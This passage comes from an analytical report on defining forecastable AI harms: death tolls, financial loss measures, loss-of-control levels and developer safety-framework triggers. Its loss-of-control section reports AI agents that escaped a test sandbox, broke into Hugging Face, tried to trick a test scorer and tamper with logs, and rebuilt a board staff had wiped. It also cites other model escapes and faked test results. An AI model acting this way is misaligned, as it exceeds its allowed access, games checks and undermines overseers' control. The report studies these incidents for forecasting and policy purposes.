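Other changes can also hide an effect. In July 2022, about four months before ChatGPT came out, the United States launched 988, a three-digit suicide hotline number. Researchers found that from then through 2024, suicides at ages 15 to 34 were 11% below projections, a difference of more than 4,300 deaths, according to Scientific American. *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years of new 988* (Shastri, 2026) gives the ages as 15 to 23, but there are too few suicides at those ages for an 11% fall to amount to thousands. If chatbots caused 500 suicides a year among people aged 15 to 34 over the same period, the hotline would look less effective than it was. Chatbots may also talk some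 people out of suicide, and the total would show only the net effect.

Forecasters would also have to wait for the data. Ahmad and colleagues say that final US figures usually come out 11 months after the end of the year, so a question about deaths in 2027 should stay open until at least December 2028.

### Sudden failures and scattered deaths

Counting excess deaths works best when many people die in one place within a few days. Acosta and Irizarry found that 834 people died in Louisiana on the day the levees broke in Hurricane Katrina, compared with about 100 on a normal day. The excess was about 36 times the Poisson limit, so any reasonable baseline would have revealed it.

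Deaths from an AI-caused blackout could be detectable at a much lower toll. A region of five million people has about 375 deaths in three days, so the Poisson limit is 39, and a blackout that killed 50 people would just exceed it. If it happened during a heatwave, the baseline would have to allow for the heat. If an AI miscalculated doses and killed 30 patients in a month, the deaths would also stand out at a hospital that usually has 100 a month. Investigators there could then read the patients' records and perhaps name the victims.

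A question about a blackout could define the toll like this:

> The toll is the central estimate of excess deaths in the affected area during the 90 days after the failure began, published by the national statistics office or in a government-commissioned study. If there are several estimates, the toll is the latest one published within two years of the failure. If there is none, the toll is the number of death certificates that mention the failure.

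The same wording would be useless for small risks spread over many people. Suppose a diagnostic AI killed one additional patient a year in each of America's roughly 6,000 hospitals. No hospital would notice one more death. The national toll of 6,000 would exceed the Poisson limit for all US deaths, but total deaths rose by almost 22,000 between 2024 and 2025, so statisticians couldn't pick out the AI's share.

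## Estimating financial losses from AI

Money ought to be easier to count than deaths, because companies keep accounts and stock exchanges publish prices. But "$1 billion in damage" could refer to any of several amounts, and most questions don't specify which:

- direct loss, meaning money, property or data that the victim no longer has
- repair cost, such as the wages of the people who restore the computers
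- business interruption, the profit a company loses while it can't operate
- money transferred to thieves, which is a loss to the victim but a gain to somebody else
- insured loss, the part that insurers pay
- fall in market value, which is the drop in the share price multiplied by the number of shares.

These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice. Suppose a cyberattack costs a company $1.2 billion, and its insurance pays up to $500 million for losses above $200 million. The insured loss is $500 million, which is part of the $1.2 billion. The share price will probably fall too, partly because investors expect the same lost profits.

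Some losses are also smaller when the question covers the whole economy instead of one company. If an airline's computers fail, many of its stranded passengers buy tickets from a rival, which gains part of what the airline loses.

### One outage, six amounts

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 could pass or fail a $1 billion threshold, depending on how losses are measured. The best-known estimate comes from Parametrix, which insures businesses against technology failures. It combined data on which companies relied on CrowdStrike's software with a model of what an outage would cost each of them. It estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The worldwide total must have been higher, since the estimate left out smaller and foreign companies.

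Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, because large companies tend to have high deductibles and low coverage limits. Delta Air Lines calculated its own loss from its accounts. It lost $380 million in revenue and spent another $170 million, mostly on stranded passengers and crews, but saved $50 million on fuel, for a net loss of $500 million.

| Measure | Amount | Over $1 billion? |
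|---|---|---|
| Fall in CrowdStrike's market value over 12 days | About $25 billion | Yes |
| Fortune 500 losses, from Parametrix's model | $5.4 billion | Yes |
| Insured part of those losses | $0.54 to $1.08 billion | Probably not |
| Delta's net loss | $500 million | No |
| Repair, assuming half an hour per computer at $60 an hour | $255 million | No |
| Money stolen | None | No |

The repair figure is only an illustration, based on Microsoft's count of 8.5 million affected computers.

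### NotPetya, the flash crash and DeepSeek

The $10 billion estimate for NotPetya came from the White House, which never published a breakdown. Six of the largest corporate victims reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion is an estimate of what everyone else lost. Even a single company's loss can be uncertain. The drug maker Merck first put its loss at about $870 million, but later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. They refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war and Western governments had blamed Russia's military for the attack. Merck won in court and settled with the last insurers in January 2024, more than six years after the attack, so a question based on insured losses would need a very late deadline.

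Market values are much quicker to calculate, but they can be misleading. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push down American share prices, and companies briefly lost about $1 trillion in market value. Prices recovered most of the fall within the hour, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at extreme prices. Investors who sold near the bottom lost money if their trades stood, but the buyers gained the same amount.

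Manifold's $1 billion market excludes a "zero-sum temporary market crash that soon recovers" and gives the flash crash as an example. It doesn't define "soon". On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model, Nvidia's share price fell from $142.62 to $118.42. With about 24.5 billion shares, this reduced the chipmaker's value by

24.5 billion × $24.20 ≈ $593 billion.

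Technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in market value, and Nvidia's shares didn't return to their old price until June. Investors had decided that AI might need fewer chips than they'd expected; nothing had malfunctioned or been attacked. A question about "financial losses caused by AI" could still resolve yes if it didn't exclude falls in share prices.

A $1 billion threshold is also very low for a company as large as Nvidia. Its market value falls by $1 billion whenever its share price drops by just over four cents, which happens on many ordinary trading days.

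### Fraud in the FBI's figures

Fraud consists of a huge number of separate thefts, so there is no single event to investigate. Figures for American losses usually come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Fraud made up about 85% of the 2025 total, including $8.6 billion lost to fake investments.

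The total is therefore mostly money transferred to thieves, and it leaves out much of the damage from other attacks. For ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until they pay, the FBI normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help with repairs. The losses counted from the 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 came to only $32 million. Most of the cost of NotPetya, an attack disguised as ransomware, was of the kinds the FBI excludes. A similar attack could do billions of dollars in damage and barely change the total.

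Many victims never complain to the FBI, often because they are embarrassed or don't expect to get their money back. Researchers correct for this by dividing reported losses by the share they think victims report. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) used surveys of victims to estimate that online scams and crimes cost Americans at least $119 billion in 2024. The federation's update, summarised in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), put the 2025 total at $148.2 billion, or 7.1 times the FBI's figure. That implies victims report about 14% of their losses.

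Nobody knows what share of fraud losses is reported. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects its own fraud reports, estimated that people aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, an eightfold range (ConsumerAffairs, *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*).

A forecaster can ignore under-reporting if a question is about reported losses and victims keep reporting the same share of their losses. But if that share rose from 14% to 20%, the FBI's total would grow by more than 40% without any increase in crime.

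In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints as "AI related". It labelled 22,364 that year, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses. The label means only that the complaint mentions AI, so the figure is not strictly AI's share of the losses. It could include money paid for a fake "AI trading robot" even if the thieves used no AI, and it would omit money sent after hearing a cloned voice if the victim still believed the voice was real. The FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

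The Consumer Federation estimated losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, which is the FBI's figure of $893 million multiplied by 7.1. The multiplier corrects for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

### LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime

LEAP avoids the need to label individual crimes. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the FBI's total under slow and rapid AI progress. The difference between the two forecasts is a rough estimate of how much the additional progress would add to the total, by the same reasoning used to estimate excess deaths.

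| Median expert forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Gap | $6 billion | $15 billion | $24 billion |
| Gap as a share of the rapid total | 19% | 30% | 34% |

The gap is only part of AI's contribution to cybercrime. Even in the slow scenario, criminals can use AI to write scam messages and clone voices. Losses from these crimes appear in both rows, so subtracting one row from the other cancels them out.

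The gap could also be too large, because the two scenarios differ in more than AI. The 2026 forecasts suggest that this is a problem. The survey closed in June 2026, when almost half the year was over, yet the experts' forecasts for that year already differed by $6 billion between the scenarios. Faster progress in the remaining months could explain some of the difference, but some forecasters may have treated the rapid scenario as a sign that AI was already more useful to criminals than they had thought.

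The FBI's total for 2031 can test only one of the two forecasts, but both can be compared with past growth. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The forecast for slow progress implies growth of about 14% a year to 2031, and the forecast for rapid progress implies about 22%. At the old rate, losses would reach $86 billion by 2031, well above the median forecast for rapid progress. But the experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more if progress is rapid. Many of them expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause of future losses.

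### How much did the Binance theft cost?

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The cost of the theft depends on whose losses count and when they are measured.

Even the amount stolen varies slightly between reports. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) gives $6.34 billion, while Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) gives $6.4 billion. Cryptocurrency prices can change by several per cent in a day, so a question should specify when to value the coins.

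Blockchain security experts told Greig that about $3 billion had been frozen, so the thieves could no longer move it. If Binance gets all of that back, its loss falls to about $3.3 billion. Customers lost far less, because the company used its reserves to replace the missing coins. By 3 November it had replaced 98% of the affected assets, which would leave roughly $127 million unreplaced.

| Measure | Amount | Over $1 billion? |
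|---|---|---|
| Coins stolen | $6.3 billion | Yes |
| Coins stolen, minus those frozen | About $3.3 billion | Yes |
| Customers' assets not yet replaced on 3 November | About $127 million | No |
| Net loss to the world from the transfer alone | About zero | No |

The last row would be a strange basis for a question, because in it North Korea's gain cancels out Binance's loss. It also excludes the cost of the investigation and of shutting the exchange for several days. But a writer who excludes every "zero-sum" loss, as Manifold does for market crashes, would exclude most thefts and frauds too.

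A question could avoid these problems by defining the loss like this:

> The loss is the value of money and property taken or destroyed, plus repair costs and profits lost in the first 90 days, in 2026 dollars. Stolen assets count at their market price at the time of the theft. Anything returned to the owner within a year does not count. Insurance payouts and a company's payments to its own customers do not reduce the loss. Falls in share prices do not count.

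On this definition, the Binance theft would pass a $1 billion threshold even if the company recovered all $3 billion of the frozen coins.

### Did AI cause the loss?

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* (Landymore, 2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets tried to install a popular AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team.

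The hackers then approached another engineer with a fake job offer. In September the engineer downloaded an interview "assignment" containing malicious code, which took over a development tool on the engineer's computer. In October the hackers used that computer to hijack an AI tool belonging to Binance.

The first AI tool was mainly bait, since an advertisement for any popular software might have worked. The hijacked tool is much more likely to count as a cause. A judge applying the but-for test would have to ask whether the hackers could have stolen the coins without it, using the access they already had. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Even if he is right, the theft could have depended on that tool.

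The table applies several clauses to the theft, using the $6.3 billion figure. The last row is a hypothetical question that takes only the phrase "cause or materially enable" from SB 1047.

| Question or definition | Is the loss large enough? | Is AI's role sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, $1 billion in losses | Yes | Probably not, because people led the attack |
| Manifold, $100 million from loss of control | Yes | No, because it excludes misuse |
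| Metaculus, $1 billion from a malfunction | Yes | No, because people gave the orders |
| LEAP, $100 billion or 50 deaths | No | Debatable |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Probably, if stolen coins count as property damage | Probably not, unless the AI acted without meaningful human oversight |
| "Cause or materially enable" $1 billion in losses | Yes | Probably, if the hijacked tool gave the hackers important help |

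If the theft doesn't qualify, Manifold's $1 billion market may still resolve as N/A for 2026 rather than "no", which would cancel the trades. Its creator has said this will happen for any year with a borderline event but no clear one.

A question that asked only whether people had *blamed* AI could easily resolve yes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) describes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as blaming AI for the breach. The remark it quotes is less specific: "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". (The article also calls the theft a "nine-figure breach", although $6.3 billion has ten figures.)

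The theft could also affect LEAP's cybercrime forecasts, which the panel made four months earlier. If the FBI includes it in the 2026 total, the theft alone would be enough to raise losses from the slow-progress forecast of $25 billion to the rapid-progress forecast of $31 billion. But the FBI may well leave it out. Its 2025 complaint data probably omitted the about $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, in February 2025, even though the FBI had publicly blamed North Korea. The 2025 report lists $1.3 billion in losses from personal data breaches, $435 million from other data breaches and $19 million from malware, and none of these categories is large enough to contain the Bybit theft.

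## Defining loss-of-control events that outsiders can observe

Loss of control means roughly that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they can't promptly stop or correct it. The October 2026 theft from Binance was misuse because people carried it out; the FBI blamed North Korean hackers. If AI agents had taken the coins without anyone telling them to, it would have been a loss of control, but the exchange's records might have looked much the same. The difference depends on what somebody told the agents to do, which usually only the company running them knows.

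### Published definitions

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less demanding and requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If engineers couldn't shut down a model but knew how to regain control within a few days, the case would meet the code's definition but not the report's.

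Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, proposed a scale instead of a single definition in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The scale grades cases by severity and persistence, from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control.

Some legislators have used much broader wording. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, a system is in a loss-of-control scenario if it operates beyond the scope its designers intended. A shoe shop's chatbot that gives medical advice would qualify. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to report certain events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, these events include loss-of-control scenarios, incidents that kill at least ten people or do $100 million in damage, and models that sabotage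 a shutdown order or hide their capabilities or past actions from monitoring. SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it.

These definitions combine five things that somebody could check, though not always from outside:

- **Action outside authorisation.** The operator's instructions show what the system had permission to do, and the owner of any computer it entered can say whether they let it in.
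- **Effect on third parties.** The victim can usually report this without the developer's help.
- **Concealment.** Investigators need to compare what the system did with what it recorded or told its operators.
- **Persistence after a stop order.** This requires a record of the order and of what the system did next.
- **Time to regain control.** Someone has to decide when the clock starts and stops.

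### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities and intended to keep them in an environment cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

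| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission during training. An internal team noticed some of this behaviour in late May |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff made repairs that also wiped an unauthorised message board, and the agents rebuilt it |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents entered outside systems, including Hugging Face's internal systems from 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
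| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which had meanwhile gone further into OpenAI's own network. Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports |

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. In its first statement, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company said that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. For five days, the best public evidence was consistent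 with criminals using an AI agent, and only OpenAI's records could show that nobody had ordered the attack.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices (METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). They counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Roughly 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed that figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

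The known damage was small for an attack of that size. The agents obtained some credentials and a limited amount of private data, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that in August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security. OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outside investigators couldn't judge how serious that failure was because they had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

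The time to regain control could be anything from less than a day to almost eight weeks, depending on which events mark its start and end. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, ten days after an agent first entered an outside system and 54 days after one first reached the internet. Counting only the time agents were inside Hugging Face's internal systems gives about two days.

Even the end of that period is disputed. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity, but Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the agents had already achieved their goals and left. A question about how long an AI stays out of control should specify whether the AI leaving on its own counts as regaining control.

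### Unprecedented, obedient and not reportable

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". This describes how new and how skilled the attack was. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI lost control, because the same description would also fit an attack the company had ordered.

In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the system had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, disagreed in the same article. He said "rogue" fits behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and that breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Woodward's test was whether the system had turned against its task, while Hobbhahn's was whether it had respected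 the limits on how to do it.

Later evidence partly supports both experts. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI traced the attack to attempts to cheat on the test. But Woodward's description omits that the test called for a particular kind of solution, and one agent wrote during the attack that it was "arguably unauthorized". "Rogue" is a bad word for a forecasting question because two experts who agree on the facts can give opposite answers. Both would have answered yes if the question had asked whether the agent acted "without the permission of the computer's owner".

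At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. This is plainly right for three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The clause that sounds most relevant covers "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and nobody was hurt. The clause on access to a model's weights also requires death or bodily injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the harm here was far below that scale.

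The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. In the text AGORA reproduces, the model must deceptively subvert its developer's "controls or monitoring" "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that isn't obvious from the text. In the exclusion, "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer during a hacking test.

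The public now also has evidence of deception that it didn't have when Snow spoke. The investigators found that agents had spent days trying to trick the test's scorer and had tried to tamper with logs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). It is debatable whether a scorer is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", though logs come closer. Someone would then have to decide whether the risk of catastrophe had "materially increased", and the law provides no test for that. California's answer is defensible, but the wording of this clause allows other answers too.

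State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That seems likely. The vetoed bill's reportable incidents didn't have to involve an injury, and they included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

The table shows how the incident fares under each definition.

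| Definition | Does the incident count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No | OpenAI had a way to regain control |
| EU code of practice | Debatable | Whether staff who hadn't noticed the agents could "reliably" direct them |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | The agents went beyond their intended scope |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | The event must be "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" |
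| SB 53, loss of control | No | Nobody died or was injured |
| SB 53, deception | Debatable | The purpose of the test, and whether catastrophic risk increased |
| SB 1047, reportable incidents | Probably | The agents acted autonomously, if this increased the risk of critical harm |

The AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of why the country needs their bill, but the bill's exclusion for structured testing would probably have exempted the incident from reporting. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew about the attack. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

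### How forecasting questions handle it

The Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027* concerns a more serious possibility, that the "swarm" of agents exfiltrated (copied out) any OpenAI model weights. Someone with a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission. In early September, 14 forecasters gave this a 7% chance. Exfiltration is plausible because the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters by 19 July, although OpenAI has not reported any theft of weights.

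Because the question includes the word "confirmed", the 7% is roughly the probability that the agents took weights multiplied by the chance that someone would confirm the theft by the end of the year. If a forecaster thinks half of such thefts would be confirmed in time, an answer of 7% implies a 14% chance that the theft happened. OpenAI has most of the evidence, so confirmation would have to come from the company, an investigator it let in, or somebody who found the weights elsewhere.

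A "yes" on Metaculus might not settle a similar Manifold market, *Will a major AI lab announce*, which stood at 41% in May. The market requires OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta to disclose that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the weights of a proprietary model were stolen. The author almost certainly had human thieves in mind, and a trader could argue that a company's own test can't count as a cyberattack against it. The opposite argument seems stronger because the agents did attack OpenAI's network, but someone would need to rule on it.

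The incident easily qualifies as an event under Manifold's $100 million market because it fits all three of the market's descriptions: the agents acted in ways their developer didn't intend, evaded oversight and behaved autonomously in harmful ways. OpenAI itself said the actions were misaligned with the agents' tasks, though a trader who agreed with Woodward might still invoke the exclusion for systems "operating as designed". But nobody has published a loss anywhere near the $100 million the market requires. The market's 25% price from May predates the attack, so it doesn't show how traders judged it.

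People could still argue about two sums. The first is the $100 million that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for to help the platform's users build cyber defences. His request doesn't measure damage, and the market requires more than $100 million. The second is the cost of OpenAI's delay to some of its largest training runs. If idle computers cost the company $10 million a day, an eleven-day delay would pass the threshold, but only if the market's creator accepted a precaution as damage "directly" caused by the agents.

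Manifold's market on serious damage to a major company has a different gap, because it only counts damage by an agent that the company's own people started. The company must also be worth over $10 billion. The damage to Hugging Face wouldn't count, because the agents came from outside, but damage to OpenAI could.

The incident killed nobody, so it doesn't affect questions whose only threshold is a number of deaths. But if the agents had shut down hospitals and killed a million people, the behaviour OpenAI's staff noticed in May would have been an argument for resolving both the Metaculus malfunction question and Manifold's rogue-AI market "no", because of their exclusions for negligence and ignored risks.

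### Similar incidents at other developers

The Hugging Face attack was one of several escapes, and others came before it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how developers soon found more at their own companies that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered outside organisations' systems without permission. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did so during testing, and the OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) labels this breach an incident because unauthorised access is itself a harm. Reuters later linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

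A database can also give the wrong date. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) puts the Hugging Face break-in on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement and more than a week after the agents lost access. A question about events before 20 July could resolve wrongly if it relied on that entry.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A forecaster can't use 44 as a base rate for escapes, because the count includes very different events, such as faked test results. The true number of escapes is also unknown. KQED pointed out that no law requires developers to disclose them publicly, so a company with none on record may have had escapes it didn't report.

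Some escapes are partly authorised. KQED described a case from April 2026 in which a researcher dared an early Mythos model from Anthropic to get out of a sealed-off system and send a message. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had authorised the break-out but apparently not the internet access. A forecasting question only about whether a model "escaped its test environment" would count the authorised break-out.

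### Five levels of lost control

A single yes-or-no question about "loss of control" would count the Hugging Face attack and a permanent escape as the same event, so it is better to ask about several levels of severity. Each level in the table includes all the conditions of the rows above it, so a more serious level can't have a higher probability than a less serious one. "Operator" means whoever started the system.

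| Level | What must happen | Evidence needed | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised access | An AI system enters a computer, account or network without the owner's permission, and nobody told it to attack or to enter that target | The owner's confirmation, plus the operator's records or an investigator's account of the instructions | Yes |
| 2. Effect on a third party | It copies or changes private data, or interrupts a service, at an organisation other than its operator | A statement from the affected organisation, or its logs | Yes |
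| 3. Slow recovery | More than 72 hours pass between the first unauthorised access and the operator stopping the system | Times from both organisations' logs | Yes |
| 4. Failed stop order | The system is still acting 72 hours after its operator tried to shut down all of its activity | A dated record of the attempt, and evidence of later activity by the same system | No evidence |
| 5. Beyond recall | At least one copy is still acting 90 days after that attempt, and neither the operator nor a government can stop it | Repeated observations by two independent investigators, plus an official admission that attempts to stop it have failed | No evidence |

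The 72-hour and 90-day cutoffs are arbitrary, but anyone with the logs can apply them. The incident qualifies as level 3 because that level counts the time until the *operator* has stopped the system. Hugging Face removed the agents from its internal systems in about two days, but they were active in OpenAI's network for almost another week.

For Level 4, the table requires an attempt to shut down everything, so ordinary repairs don't count as stop orders. After the July outage, OpenAI's staff closed off one of the agents' routes and wiped the message board, but the agents soon found new routes and rebuilt the board. This shows that the agents could get around a repair, but not that they resisted a shutdown, because the staff hadn't tried to end all their activity and had restarted the tests.

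Concealment needs a separate question, because it can happen at any level or without an escape. The question could resolve yes if an AI system altered a log, disabled monitoring or gave its operator false information about its actions, without being instructed to. Outsiders can rarely establish this, because the developer would have to publish the original records or let investigators compare them with the altered ones, as METR's team did.

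Level 1 has already happened several times in 2026, so forecasts of whether it will happen again would be close to 100%. A better question would ask how many organisations will confirm such access in a given year. The question writer also has to decide whether to count accounts separately. OpenAI found that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and it distinguished these from the "platform-level" break-in. Counting organisations would make this one event with several victims, while the number of accounts counted would depend on how thoroughly OpenAI had searched.

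The deadline should allow for late discoveries. The German website incident took place in May but wasn't public knowledge until after the Hugging Face attack, so a question that closed in June would have missed it. A question about events in 2027 might accept evidence until the end of 2028.

The visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted by mistake would fall short of level 1. Its operators had never meant it to submit real forms, but the State Department's website was open to the public, so the model didn't enter anything without the owner's permission. Including such cases would require a lower level for any unauthorised action, and most events at that level would probably be trivial mistakes.

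Level 5 is hard to prove because a well-hidden copy leaves nothing to observe, so a "no" resolution would mean only that nobody had found one. The levels refer to the operator rather than the developer because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can never recall these models, but a criminal who runs one on a private server may have perfect control of it.

An operator could also lose control of a self-spreading program. Matias and Zhang describe how, in June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it moves between devices. If someone released such a worm and then couldn't stop it, that would be both misuse and a loss of control. The table excludes this case at level 1 because the operator told the worm to attack. A government planning for emergencies would want to include it, and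 could do so by dropping the condition that the operator didn't instruct the behavior.

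## Developer and government declarations as triggers

Outsiders can rarely test for dangerous capabilities, because they don't have access to unreleased models and a realistic test of whether an AI can help make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish. A question writer can instead have the question resolve when a developer announces that a model has reached a capability threshold in its safety framework. The announcement has a date and an author, so it is easy to check. But it doesn't always mean that the model has the capability, because companies often make such announcements when they merely can't rule the capability out.

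### Three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage, and the fourth covers automated research.

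OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a tracked level triggers assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical.

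These differences matter for any question about "a leading AI company". For example, Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported that Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public in April 2026 amid concerns about the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it could not declare that the model had crossed one.

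Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most complicated. The company can declare it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also declare it met if it observes *or expects* AI progress at twice the rate there would be without AI's help, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of progress in one would be a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

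In February 2026, the wording of Anthropic's policy could be read as setting the threshold at either doubled researcher productivity or doubled progress. Five weeks later, after readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic clarified that doubling productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress. Anyone who made a forecast in between could have had a much easier threshold in mind.

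### Found, expected or not ruled out

A company makes a positive finding when it concludes that a model has the capability, and a precautionary declaration when it applies the safeguards without reaching that conclusion. Most of the main declarations so far have been precautionary.

| Date | Model | Declaration | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards against weapons misuse | It could not rule out the capability |
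| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | It had no definitive evidence, but treated the model as High |
| Spring 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early-warning alert for cyberattacks | A later version might soon reach the critical level |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning alert for weapons | The model had reached the alert level, which is below the critical one |
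| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | It could not rule out the capability |
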